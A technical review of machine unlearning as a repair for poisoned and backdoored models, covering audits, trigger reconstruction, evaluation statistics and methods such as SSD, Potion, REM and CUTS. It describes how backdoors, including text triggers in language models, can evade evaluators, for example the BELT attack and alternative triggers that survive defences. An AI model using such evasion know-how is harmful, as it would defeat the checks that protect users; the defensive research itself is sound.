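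The test should work better on larger inputs. In the extreme case where $g$ is an exact copy of the noise, $I$ equals $\|\xi\|/\varepsilon_p$. This is about $\sqrt{d}$ for an input of $d$ numbers, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. (The paper gives $\sqrt{d/2}$ because it divides by a different quantity in this example.) Real networks are far from this extreme, but the score rose when the experimenters enlarged the images from 26 to 32 pixels a side.

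Making the Gaussian poison for ResNet-18 takes about half a minute, compared with half an hour for the targeted attack and a week for the indiscriminate one. The experimenter must add the noise before training, so the test can compare unlearning methods in a laboratory, but a developer who finds someone else's poison in a finished model cannot use the test on those samples.

### A stronger audit is still an audit

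Pawelczyk and colleagues interpret the Gaussian score as a membership inference attack, and their results show why it should not be used to measure repair. The table gives figures for 750 Gaussian poisons on CIFAR-10.

| Model | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| EUk | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
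| Noisy fine-tuning | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Clean retraining | 1.0% | 89.9% |

Before unlearning, the true positive rate was 2.8%, so fine-tuning removed none of the signal. A privacy auditor would therefore reject the fine-tuned model, but a developer concerned with accuracy would accept it, because it is as accurate as the cleanly retrained one. Noisy fine-tuning is better for privacy because it removed most of the signal, but worse for the developer because it lost 2.6 points of accuracy.

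The Gaussian results therefore show that the standard audit is weak, because it passed models that still depended on the deleted noise. The evidence that unlearning failed to repair accuracy comes instead from the targeted and backdoor experiments, in which the models kept giving wrong answers.

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely for language models. It recommends tests based on poisoning because they examine a model's behaviour rather than its ability to reproduce deleted text. That is a good reason to use targeted, backdoor and indiscriminate poisons, but it doesn't apply to Gaussian poisons, which test for information about particular samples.

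The paper also compares its audits on one set of models and measures repair on others. It reports results for both the low-loss attack and the Gaussian score, but gives no low-loss results for models in which a targeted attack or backdoor survived unlearning. Those models might well pass the low-loss audit, since it detects so little, but the experiments don't show this.

On GPT-2, the Gaussian signal was weak even before unlearning. The experimenters added the noise to the numerical vectors that represent words, since they could not add it to the words themselves. With 1.5% of the reviews poisoned, the true positive rate before unlearning was 11.9% at a false positive rate of 10%. That is about seven more reviews than chance out of 375, so there was little for any method to remove. With 2.5% poisoned, the rate was 14.3%. Noisy fine-tuning lowered it to 11.0% and SCRUB to 13.0%, but accuracy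 fell to about 81% or 82%, compared with 88.5% for clean retraining. These figures give little support to the paper's claim that SCRUB does well against Gaussian poison on GPT-2.

SSD could not remove the Gaussian poison from ResNet-18 at any setting tried. Stronger settings began to reduce accuracy while many of the deleted images remained detectable. SSD had earlier succeeded against a white patch in a fixed corner, and Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the contrast to their more adversarial attacks. A simpler reason may be that a fixed patch gives SSD a few weights to target, while each image's Gaussian noise is different, so the poisons share no pattern. None of the image experiments used a fixed patch, so they don't contradict the earlier result.

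### Is the damage too large, or in the wrong direction?

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why the methods failed. The first is that poison moves the weights much further than ordinary data does, and unlearning runs out of compute before it can move them back. To test this, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from a clean ResNet-18 and compared the effect of removing 384 poisoned samples with that of removing 384 random clean ones. The poisoned samples had shifted the weights much further.

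Theory partly supports this. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, prove that a single extreme sample can move the best weights arbitrarily far, so that unlearning takes longer than retraining. For example, if 999 numbers have a mean of 0 and someone adds 1,000,000, the mean becomes 1,000. An unlearning procedure that starts from 1,000 is further from the correct mean of 0 than almost any fresh guess would be.

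Their result is for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point and curve upwards around it in every direction. On such losses each step of gradient descent removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the number of steps needed to reduce a distance $D$ to a tolerance $t$ is roughly

$$k\approx\frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{D}{t}$$

where $c$ depends on the problem. A shift ten times as large adds $2.3/c$ steps, however large it was to begin with. Distance alone is therefore a good explanation only if the shift is enormous or progress is very slow.

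Experiments on ordinary images also found that harder data takes longer to unlearn. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) used the size of each training image's gradients during training to estimate how much it had influenced the model. They built five deletion sets of 1,000 images, from low influence to high. Fine-tuning eventually came within 5% of a retrained model, but it took longer to unlearn the sets with more influence, whether measured by accuracy, a membership attack or the Gaussian score. This is more encouraging than the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues, but these deletion sets did not contain images that an attacker had designed to cause wrong answers.

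Fine-tuning made steady progress against indiscriminate poison as the number of passes grew, which fits the first hypothesis. Its failure against Gaussian poison is harder to reconcile with that hypothesis. Ten passes left the signal unchanged, even though noise that barely affects accuracy seems unlikely to cause a very large shift.

The second hypothesis is about direction. Poison may shift the weights in a direction that training on clean data cannot reverse. Linear regression makes the idea precise. With weights $\theta$, the gradient of the squared error on a sample $(x,y)$ is

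$$\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta\cdot x-y)^2=(\theta\cdot x-y)\,x$$

which is always a multiple of $x$. Suppose poison has added a component $v$ to the weights that is orthogonal to every clean input, so that $v\cdot x=0$. No update on clean data can then change $v$, however long the training lasts. To remove it, a method has to use the poisoned samples or change the weights in some other way.

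But $v$ has no effect on clean inputs, because by the same equation $(\theta+v)\cdot x=\theta\cdot x$. This damage would appear only on unusual inputs, such as those with a trigger. The second hypothesis therefore fits backdoors and targeted attacks, where ordinary accuracy stays high and fine-tuning does little. It also fits the success of noisy fine-tuning against Gaussian poison, since random noise moves the weights in every direction.

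Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this explanation on indiscriminate poisoning, the attack it suits least. They generated 10,000 artificial samples with 1,000 features each, and gave 950 of the features almost no variation, so that clean data would have very little influence on the weights for those features. As predicted, the updates from clean samples were nearly orthogonal to the change needed to remove the poison. The experiment shows that the mechanism can occur in data built to allow it. In the real ResNet-18, fine-tuning on clean data reversed 80% or more of the damage from the same kind of attack, so the mechanism cannot have prevented the repair of most of that damage.

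Both tests also used linear models, which have only a single layer of weights to correct. The EUk results suggest that indiscriminate poison does most of its harm in the early layers of a deep network. If so, a linear model trained on clean features cannot reproduce that harm.

Gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD also failed to repair the models reliably, even though they use the poisoned samples.

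### A broader comparison finds no consistent winner

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using the settings each method's inventors recommended. It too assumes that the developer has found every poisoned sample.

The privacy audits often disagreed with each other. One experiment deleted 1,000 clean images of aeroplanes and measured what percentage of them a membership attack classified as unseen. Several versions of the attack were run, using different features of the model's output. For SalUn, a method that adjusts only the weights most relevant to the deletion set, the result was 0% when the attack used whether the answer was correct and 99.3% when it used the model's confidence. A retrained model scored 6.6% and 13.7%, respectively. One version of the attack classified all the images as unseen even before unlearning. SSD scored 100%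 on both correctness and confidence, but it did so by misclassifying every deleted aeroplane, and its test accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

For poisoning, Li and colleagues first swapped labels between five pairs of classes, with 2,500 or 5,000 false labels in total. They measured test accuracy and how often the model gave the false labels on the deletion set, which they interpret as the attack's success rate. With 2,500 false labels, several methods, including ℓ1-sparse unlearning, restored test accuracy, but the resulting models still gave the false labels for the manipulated training images. With 5,000, ℓ1-sparse unlearning struck the best balance of all the methods, while PGU, which had restored test accuracy at 2,500, no longer did. A developer could not have predicted either change from the smaller experiment.

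If a method restores test accuracy but the model still predicts the false labels on the training images, the method has repaired the general fault but not the individual errors. Li and colleagues count this as a failure to unlearn, but many developers would find the repair useful.

They also tested a backdoor by adding a small patch to 5,000 images and relabelling them as aeroplanes. Most methods lowered the backdoor's success rate and kept accuracy on clean images high. These results look much better than those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, probably in part because a fixed patch with false labels is a cruder manipulation than slight changes to correctly labelled images. Five methods did badly, including three that had lowered the attack's success rate on swapped labels. The worst, L-CODEC, made the model classify almost every image as an aeroplane.

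The choice of measure may also explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues include aeroplanes among the patched test images, so a perfectly repaired model has an attack success rate of about 10%, the same as a model that guesses at random on patched images. Corrected accuracy would distinguish these two models, but accuracy on clean images would not, because a model can be very accurate on clean images and still guess whenever the patch appears.

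## How can repair be measured when the affected inputs or the correct labels are unknown?

Researchers who add a white patch to training images know where the patch is, which images have it and the correct label for each image. A developer who discovers poison in her own training data may have only a folder of suspicious images with labels she can't trust. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the affected domain can be hard to identify, especially when an attacker hides his target or wants to lower accuracy everywhere. The measurements she can still make depend on the attack.

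### A hidden trigger

Suppose the developer has found 100 poisoned images but doesn't know what the trigger is. To compute corrected accuracy, she needs new images that contain the trigger, so she first has to extract it from the images she has.

A fixed white patch is easy to find because the same pixels are white in all 100 images. For a fainter pattern, she can average the 100 images pixel by pixel and subtract the average of many ordinary images of the same kinds. This leaves the pattern plus noise. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 vary between images by roughly 60 on a scale of 0 to 255, so an average over 100 images is uncertain by about $60/\sqrt{100} = 6$. A wave with an amplitude of 25, the relative strength that Schoepf and colleagues used for their sine-wave trigger, would be visible. Averaging fails if the patch's position changes between images or the attacker adapts the trigger to each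 image.

Once she has the trigger, she can add it to ordinary test images, whose correct labels she already knows.

Trigger inversion is an alternative that needs no poisoned images. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, describe the best-known version, Neural Cleanse, which searches for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(M((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot t),\, y_t\big) + \sigma \sum m$$

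Here $M$ is the model, $x$ a clean image and $y_t$ the label the attacker may have chosen. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern replaces the image there. The first term favors patterns that make the model predict $y_t$, and the second keeps the mask small. The developer repeats the search for every label and looks for a label that needs an unusually small mask.

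The search works only if the trigger is a small patch. Cheng and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on groups of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. It classified 88% correctly when the trigger was a patch that worked on every image. For four other attacks, including photo filters and slight warping, it classified between 45% and 65% correctly (guessing would get 50%).

BEAGLE starts from about ten attacked images and splits each into a clean image and a trigger. The recovered triggers made the model misclassify images 96% of the time, compared with 45% for an earlier method. But BEAGLE also needs about 100 clean images and a generative model that can produce realistic images of the same kind. A developer working with lymph node scans may not have such a model.

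Recovering part of a text trigger can be enough. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", and the paper's method picks out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then find the rest by trying likely phrases.

### Can a reconstructed trigger be trusted?

The developer should first test the reconstructed trigger on the damaged model. If accuracy doesn't drop sharply, the reconstruction has failed, and a good score on it after unlearning would not be evidence of repair.

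A reconstructed trigger that fools the damaged model may still differ from the planted one. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that reconstructed triggers often look little like the originals, even when the method has correctly identified the attacker's label. An inaccurate trigger can still be good enough for repair. In one result the paper cites, unlearning with randomly generated images as triggers reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. Using an inaccurate trigger to measure repair is riskier, because an unlearning method might remove the model's response to the reconstructed trigger but not to the planted one.

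An attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect by training the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, as in the BELT attack that *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) describes. An evaluator who tests the model with a near-copy would find high accuracy and wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

A model can pass a test with an exact copy of the planted trigger and still contain the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that patterns quite unlike the training trigger can activate the same backdoor, and that defences which neutralise the known trigger often leave these alternatives working. High corrected accuracy on one trigger is therefore good evidence that this trigger has been neutralised, but weaker evidence that the whole backdoor has been removed.

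A low score can also mislead, because even clean models make mistakes when someone designs a patch to fool them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a programme that trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, to test detection methods. False alarms were a major problem throughout, often because detectors flagged ordinary misclassification as a backdoor. The developer can guard against this by testing the pattern on a similar model trained without the poisoned data. If that model also fails, the pattern exploits a general weakness that unlearning shouldn't be expected to fix.

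### A few unknown targets

The samples a developer has found are less useful in the targeted attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, because the attack leaves the target image unaltered, so there is no trigger for the developer to copy.

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found that poisoned training samples can be a poor substitute for the affected input. They traced the poison behind a poisoning attack on CIFAR-10, removed the samples they had flagged and retrained. The attack stopped working when they started the search from the misclassified test image, but it still succeeded every time when they started from a known poisoned training image. On CIFAR-100, starting from either image stopped the attack.

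If someone has reported the error, such as a face recognition system that admits a particular stranger, the developer can retest that input after unlearning, along with other photographs of the same person. This gives her a few yes-or-no results. Without a report, she still has a clue to the false label, because in this attack the poisoned images come from the class that the attacker wants the model to predict. She can focus on inputs that the model assigns to that class.

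Random checks won't help much if the affected inputs are rare. If the model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure among $n$ random ones is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so 1,000 checks without an error rule out a failure rate above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence. An attack on one input in a million would almost certainly go undetected. Random checks can measure retained accuracy precisely, since nearly every input is outside the affected domain, but they give no useful estimate of corrected accuracy.

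### An attack on everything

When poisoning is indiscriminate, an ordinary test set with correct labels is enough to measure corrected accuracy. But the developer doesn't know the target, which is the accuracy the model would reach if retrained on clean data. In the experiment with 750 poisons, she would have seen fine-tuning raise accuracy from 81.67% to 87.71% without knowing how much more could be recovered.

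A developer who has a version of the model from before the poison arrived can use it as a rough target. She could also train a new model on a subset of the data that she has inspected thoroughly. Because that model has less data to learn from, a repaired model should at least match its accuracy. If the repaired model still falls short of either reference, she can't tell from the comparison whether the poison or the unlearning caused the shortfall.

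### Missing labels and the choice of settings

Sometimes the developer knows that certain training labels are wrong but doesn't know the correct ones. She can then check whether unlearning has changed the model's answers on the deletion set, but not whether the new answers are correct.

The developer also needs a score to choose an unlearning method's settings before the final evaluation, and validation accuracy can be higher for a model that still has its backdoor. Goel and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1,000,000 for SSD's importance threshold. The importance ratios in their backdoored network reached only about 800, so a threshold of 1,000 or more should leave the model unchanged. An unchanged model keeps all of its validation accuracy, while the settings selected for SSD in the CIFAR-10 benchmark lowered it by almost nine points on average. A developer who looked only at validation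 accuracy would therefore choose a threshold that leaves the backdoor in place.

Goel and colleagues call the choice "surprisingly tricky" and propose a substitute that doesn't need correct labels for the deletion set. It is the equal-weight average of validation accuracy and the share $c$ of deletion-set predictions that unlearning has changed:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Acc}_{\text{val}} + c\right)$$

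The table applies it to four hypothetical models with ten classes. Every image in the deletion set has a false label, which the damaged model predicts.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Predictions changed | Substitute score | Deletion set classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged model, left alone | 90% | 0% | 45 | 0% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 90% | 50 | 10% |
| P: replaces each false label with another wrong one | 90% | 100% | 95 | 0% |
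| Q: corrects 95%, leaves the rest | 90% | 95% | 92.5 | 95% |

The score ranks P above Q, even though P has repaired nothing and Q has repaired almost everything. It also ranks a model that guesses at random above the untouched model, which correctly labels about 90% of ordinary images.

P is an extreme case, but a milder form of the same problem probably affected the benchmark. Schoepf and colleagues point out that some poisoned samples already have the right label. About a tenth of the patched CIFAR-10 images really do show aeroplanes, so a perfect repair changes only about 90% of the predictions. With 90% validation accuracy, it scores 90. A model that misclassifies the aeroplanes as well, and has lost nine points of validation accuracy, scores

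$$\tfrac{1}{2}(81 + 100) = 90.5$$

and wins. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that this explains some of SSD's large losses of accuracy in the 2024 results.

Testing the model on the poisoned images instead of the affected inputs cannot measure repair after a targeted attack with correctly labelled poisons. A good repair leaves the model's answers on the poisoned images unchanged, so it scores no better than doing nothing.

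The substitute is safer with two classes, but only if the labels in the deletion set are false. The labels on PCam's patched scans of healthy tissue, however, are correct.

### Correcting a few labels

The simplest remedy is to label the deletion set by hand and replace $c$ with the share of correct answers. P then scores 45 and Q still scores 92.5. Labelling 100 photographs of animals and vehicles takes a few minutes, but labelling lymph node scans would need a pathologist.

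The developer should withhold some of the found images from the unlearning method, since a method can do well on the images it receives without repairing the others. She could use 50 for unlearning and 50 for testing. This halves the identified fraction available for unlearning from 0.2 to 0.1. SSD still worked at that fraction in the backdoor benchmark, but methods that need most of the poison would do worse. The model has also trained on the 50 test images, so they are a weaker test than new images with the trigger.

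Validation labels may need checking too. If the validation images come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same manipulation. Suppose that half of the cats and dogs in the validation set have swapped labels, and that the model calls a picture of a cat "cat" with probability $p$ and "dog" with probability $q$. The chance that its answer matches the given label is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}q$$

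A repair that turns "dog" answers into "cat" answers raises $p$ and lowers $q$ by the same amount, so measured accuracy does not change. Repairing a backdoor lowers measured accuracy. If 50 of 5,000 validation images carry the patch and 45 of these have false labels, measured accuracy falls by 0.9 points after a perfect repair.

### A stopping rule without correct labels

Schoepf and colleagues avoid both the substitute and the validation set. They start SSD at a gentle setting and make it steadily more aggressive, measuring how often the model still gives the labels recorded for the deletion set. They stop when this accuracy falls to 20% of its original value. The remaining 20% is a buffer, so that the method doesn't have to damage the model to change answers that were right.

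On the CIFAR benchmark, the rule raised SSD's average accuracy on patched images from 83% to 88% of what clean retraining achieves. It also reduced the average loss on ordinary images from 5.7 to 3.8 points. The gain is uncertain because results varied so much between experiments, but the rule did at least as well as a much larger search.

The developer still has to choose the buffer. In tests of a modified SSD on CIFAR-10, performance dropped when the buffer was below about 10%, because the method had to misclassify the genuine aeroplanes to reach it. At 50% or more, the method stopped before it had fully removed the trigger. The right range depends on what share of the found samples have correct labels. If half of the patched PCam scans show healthy tissue, a buffer of 20% would force SSD to damage the model. She can estimate this share by labelling some of the samples, so she needs fewer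 labels with the rule but still needs some.

Model P also passes under this rule because it no longer gives the false labels. Schoepf and colleagues rely on SSD to restore correct answers when it removes the trigger's effect, and it often did restore them when the trigger was a fixed patch. A developer using another method would need to check whether that method also restores correct answers.

### What the best run shows

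SSD's results depend heavily on its settings. Goel and colleagues found that only some settings removed the backdoor at every identified fraction. When they compared settings at α = 0.5, only a few of those with the highest retained accuracy also gave high corrected accuracy.

Their account of SCRUB is less consistent. In one analysis they say that SCRUB's success against the backdoor depends heavily on its settings, but in another they call it "not too sensitive". The second analysis covers only α = 0.5, where SCRUB did poorly on the backdoor, so it probably had little success that a change of settings could affect. Against interclass confusion, SCRUB improved gradually with α across the settings they tried.

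For each point in their results, Goel and colleagues took the best of 50 runs for SSD and the best of eight for SCRUB, and used fixed settings for the other methods. They don't define "best" where they describe these searches, but Schoepf and colleagues take it to mean the run with the highest substitute score. A developer could also compute that score, given sound validation data. If "best" instead means the highest corrected accuracy, only someone who already knows the trigger and the correct labels could have chosen the same runs. The results would then show what SSD can do with ideal settings, and a developer without that knowledge should expect worse results.

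Choosing the best run separately at each α also hides whether any single setting works at every α. Developers rarely know their α, so results for one setting fixed in advance would be more useful to them.

The search also takes time. At just under two minutes per run, 50 runs of SSD take about 90 minutes, while retraining took 50 minutes in the same timings. Most of that time can be saved by computing the importance estimates once and reusing them, because they don't depend on the settings. On faster hardware, Schoepf and colleagues needed about four seconds for the estimates on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 seconds for each further setting. At that rate, 50 settings would take about 14 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for retraining. SCRUB can't save time this way because each setting needs its own training run.

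### How many test inputs are enough?

A developer who labels test inputs by hand will have few of them. If accuracy on $n$ random affected inputs is $p$, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 inputs and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. If clean retraining scores 88%, the developer can't tell whether the model is fully repaired or has missed the threshold of 79.2%. Each quadrupling of the number of labeled inputs halves the margin, to about 4 points with 400 inputs and 2 points with 1,600.

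Finding affected inputs can be harder than labelling them. If 1% of the inputs a service receives carry the trigger, and the developer can't recognise it automatically, she has to examine about 10,000 inputs to collect 100 affected ones.

Comparing two models on the same inputs makes better use of a small sample. Suppose one model is right on 86 of 100 inputs and the other on 80. If each model were tested on a separate sample of 100, the margin of error on the 6-point difference would be about 10 points. If both answered the same 100 inputs, and only the first was right on eight and only the second on two, the margin would be about 6 points. It is smaller because inputs that both models get right, or both get wrong, add no noise to the comparison.

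She should not use the same 100 inputs to choose the settings and to report the final score. If 50 settings all had a true accuracy of 80% and independent sampling errors, the best would score about 89% by luck. The errors are partly shared when every setting is tested on the same images, which makes the exaggeration smaller, but only a second sample removes it.

Adding a reconstructed trigger to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images reduces the margin of error to less than one percentage point without any new labels. This precision is of little use if the reconstruction is wrong, so even a small set of real attacked inputs is a valuable check. If the reconstruction is accurate, a model that labels 88% of the artificially triggered images correctly should mislabel about four of 30 real ones. If it mislabels 10, the developer should doubt the reconstruction before trusting the repair.

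## Have later methods repaired more, and can their scores be compared?

No method in the 2024 benchmark could repair both backdoors and confused classes when given only a small part of the bad data. Researchers have since proposed several methods that repair more. They give these methods different information and score them differently, so a higher published score doesn't always mean a better repair.

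### Which methods fail, and where

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a method's success depends on the fraction of the bad data that has been identified and on the data's regularity, meaning how much the bad samples have in common. An experimenter can measure regularity by training models without a given bad sample and counting how often they still give its false label. For a patched image, they do so almost every time, because the other patched images teach the same rule. Regularity is lowest for images with random false labels, since nothing else in the data supports those labels, and interclass confusion falls in between.

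They tested random false labels, interclass confusion and a patch backdoor, varying the fraction of bad data identified (α) over ten values from 0.1 to 1. Retraining without the deletion set performed worse as α fell, and the drop was more sudden when the bad data was more regular. A missed image with a random false label has little effect on other images, unlike a missed patched image.

Potion has the opposite weakness. This improved version of SSD, which Schoepf and colleagues published in 2024, combines their stopping rule with a new estimate of how important each weight is. SSD's estimate uses the loss, but Potion's uses the length of the network's output vector $f(x_k;\theta)$ on each of $N$ samples, so it needs no labels:

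$$\Omega_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \|f(x_k;\theta)\|}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

An earlier variant used the squared length. Since $\partial\|f\|^2/\partial\theta_i = 2\|f\|\,\partial\|f\|/\partial\theta_i$, squaring gives extra weight to samples with large outputs. Schoepf and colleagues found that squaring also spreads out the importance values and leaves more of the near-zero values they blame for SSD's loss of accuracy.

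On the benchmark's backdoors, Potion reached 93.7% of clean retraining's accuracy on patched images, compared with 83.4% for SSD. It also lost less retained accuracy, an average of 1.41 points compared with 5.68. The standard deviation of its repair score was 2 points, down from 14 for SSD, which matters to a developer who has only one model to repair. Switching to the label-free estimate added about five points of repair beyond the gain from the stopping rule. Removing the square added only about one more point but nearly halved the remaining loss of accuracy. Given a single poisoned image, Potion still averaged 68%, up from 18% for the damaged model, though with a standard deviation of 15 points.

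These results cover only backdoors. When Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues ran Potion on all three manipulations, average accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 90% to 53%. The stopping rule probably explains much of the drop. Random false labels are spread across the network, so Potion has to damage much of the network before the model stops giving those labels.

### Moving the bad data's influence into spare neurons

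REM starts by adding new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network. It then updates the original neurons to raise the loss on the deletion set, which removes much of the bad data's influence but also some useful ability. To restore that ability, it trains the original and new neurons together on the whole training set, including the bad samples. Finally, it discards the new neurons.

The joint training is meant to store the false rule in the neurons that REM will discard. Each image uses the whole original network but only a fifth of the new neurons. Each ordinary image gets its own random fifth, while all images in the deletion set share the same one. Those shared neurons are repeatedly trained on the false rule, while REM keeps the original network from relearning it. A poisoned image that the developer missed also gets a random fifth, and about a fifth of those neurons belong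 to the shared group. The model can therefore fit that image partly with the rule stored there, instead of relearning the rule in the original network.

Let $r_{tr}$ be the loss on the training set divided by its starting value, and $r_f$ the same ratio for the deletion set in the original network alone. With the settings in the paper, the joint training minimises

$$2\log(1+r_{tr})-2\log(1+r_f)$$

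(The printed formula has the opposite sign, so it would have to be maximised.) The slope of $\log(1+r_f)$ is $1/(1+r_f)$, so the push to raise the deletion set's loss weakens as that loss grows. Plain gradient ascent doesn't weaken in this way, which is one reason it can destroy a model.

The table gives averages over all three manipulations and all ten identified fractions, with 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images. "Healed" is the share of these training images that the model labels correctly. The experiments used the network at normal width and at half width.

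| Model | Healed, half width | Test accuracy, half width | Healed, full width | Test accuracy, full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 35.3% | 89.9% | 15.2% | 90.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 27.0% | 91.6% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 46.8% | 55.8% |
| Retraining without the deletion set | 53.6% | 90.5% | 44.1% | 91.5% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 65.4% | 91.3% |

The paper's headline figure, 81.2%, is for the half-width network. A smaller network memorises fewer false labels, so it needs less repair, but a developer who discovers bad data after training can't go back and choose one. REM still leads at full width, but its standard error rises from 1.6 points to 3.3, which suggests that it repairs some combinations of manipulation and α much better than others.

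The healed score also differs from corrected accuracy on new inputs. For the backdoor, scores on training images and new images rose and fell together after the experimenters excluded models with test accuracy below 80%. For random false labels, the two scores were almost unrelated, so a third of the average reflects errors the model had memorised about particular images.

Interclass confusion was also much milder here than in the 2024 benchmark, with 1,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images instead of 5,000, so nine-tenths of the labels in each class were still correct. REM's results are therefore weak evidence about whether it could repair a model that had never properly learned to tell cats from dogs.

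Schoepf and colleagues call redirection essential, but their comparison suggests it plays a smaller role. When they replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data, while still raising the loss on the deletion set, the healed score fell only from 81.2% to 77.3%. This score is an average, and the effect may be larger for backdoors at low α, where fine-tuning is most likely to bring the trigger back.

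### Learning the corruption in order to subtract it

Potion and REM both need the original training data. A company that has bought a model, or has deleted the data for legal reasons, may not have it. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a method called CUTS for this case. The developer collects a small set of new images and corrupts them on purpose, for example by adding the trigger and the attacker's label. She then fine-tunes the damaged model on them, which makes the damage worse, and records how the weights changed. To repair the model, she moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

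$$\theta_{repaired}=\theta_{damaged}-s\,(\theta_{worse}-\theta_{damaged})$$

The number $s$ controls how far the weights move. The method assumes that clean and corrupted data changed the weights in roughly separate directions during training, so that removing one change leaves the other mostly intact. This assumption holds best for networks with extensive earlier training, such as CLIP, the large pretrained image model used in the main experiments. When 60% of CIFAR-10 labels were random, CUTS raised CLIP's test accuracy from 51.9% to 91.8%, compared with 98.4% for a model trained only on the clean samples. Moving the weights by the same distance in a random direction had almost no effect.

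Asymmetric noise, which relabels examples from one class as a fixed other class, is closer to interclass confusion. At a noise rate of 40%, CUTS recovered 81% of the accuracy that CLIP had lost. In a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, it recovered only 37%, raising accuracy from 74.5% to 79.8%, compared with 88.7% for the clean model.

CUTS has no identified fraction because the developer doesn't need any of the original bad samples. She does need to know what kind of corruption occurred. Random false labels are easy to imitate, but imitating a backdoor requires recovering its trigger first.

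She also has to choose $s$. For a backdoor, Mozafari and colleagues take the smallest value that brings the attack success rate on the corrupted images down to 1%. For false labels, they check whether the model predicts the same class for images with similar internal features, and penalise models that predict too few classes. This check needs no correct labels, but it would not penalise a model that consistently called cats "dog" and dogs "cat".

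A developer who can label images correctly may find it simpler to fine-tune the model on them. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, fine-tuning on about 1,000 correctly labelled images raised accuracy from 66.4% to 71.6%. CUTS, using the same number of images with random labels, reached 69.3%. But in CLIP, fine-tuning left the patch backdoor fully working, while CUTS almost eliminated it.

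### Unlearning from a stored gradient

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* presents a method called RELOAD, designed mainly for developers who must delete private data immediately. The developer stores the gradient of the total loss at the end of training. After deleting some samples, she computes the gradient on the rest. The difference is the gradient on the deleted samples, because the total loss is a sum:

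$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(S_f)=\nabla\mathcal{L}(S_{tr})-\nabla\mathcal{L}(S_{tr}\setminus S_f)$$

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in this direction, resets selected weights to random values, and fine-tunes on the remaining data. To select the weights, it divides the size of each weight's gradient on the deletion set by the size of its gradient on all the data, much as SSD does. But SSD shrinks weights with a high ratio, while RELOAD resets weights with a low one, on the reasoning that a small gradient means the weight already fits the deleted samples well. SSD also averages squared gradients to compute its ratio, while RELOAD uses the total gradient, in which the gradients of different samples can cancel out.

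The paper reports that, with 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, RELOAD had high corrected accuracy whenever at least 10% of them had been identified, while most other methods performed poorly. This is surprising because RELOAD's last step fine-tunes to convergence on data that still contains up to 90 poisoned images, and 90 can be enough to restore a backdoor in ordinary retraining.

One possible explanation is that RELOAD had extra help. An appendix says the experimenters recreated the settings of Goel and colleagues "exactly", except that they corrected the identified samples and put them back into the training data. If that applies to the main result, RELOAD received information that the benchmark withholds. The paper also measures corrected accuracy on the manipulated data, not on newly patched test images. A developer who has found some poison already has the deletion set, so RELOAD's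 main advantage, using a stored gradient instead of that set, doesn't help her.

### Confused classes in a network of links

Kolipaka et al. (2024) report that their method, Cognac, repaired confused classes when given as little as 5% of the bad data. Cognac works on graph neural networks, which classify each item partly from the features of the items linked to it. In a network with $n$ layers, an item can affect others at most $n$ links away, so the search for damage can stop there. Cognac inverts the features of the known bad items and looks for the neighbours whose outputs change most.

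It then alternates between two kinds of training, neither of which was enough by itself. One pushes the internal representations of the affected neighbours away from those of the bad items and towards those of their other neighbours. The other raises the loss on the false labels and lowers it on the remaining data, with separate learning rates so that neither overwhelms the other.

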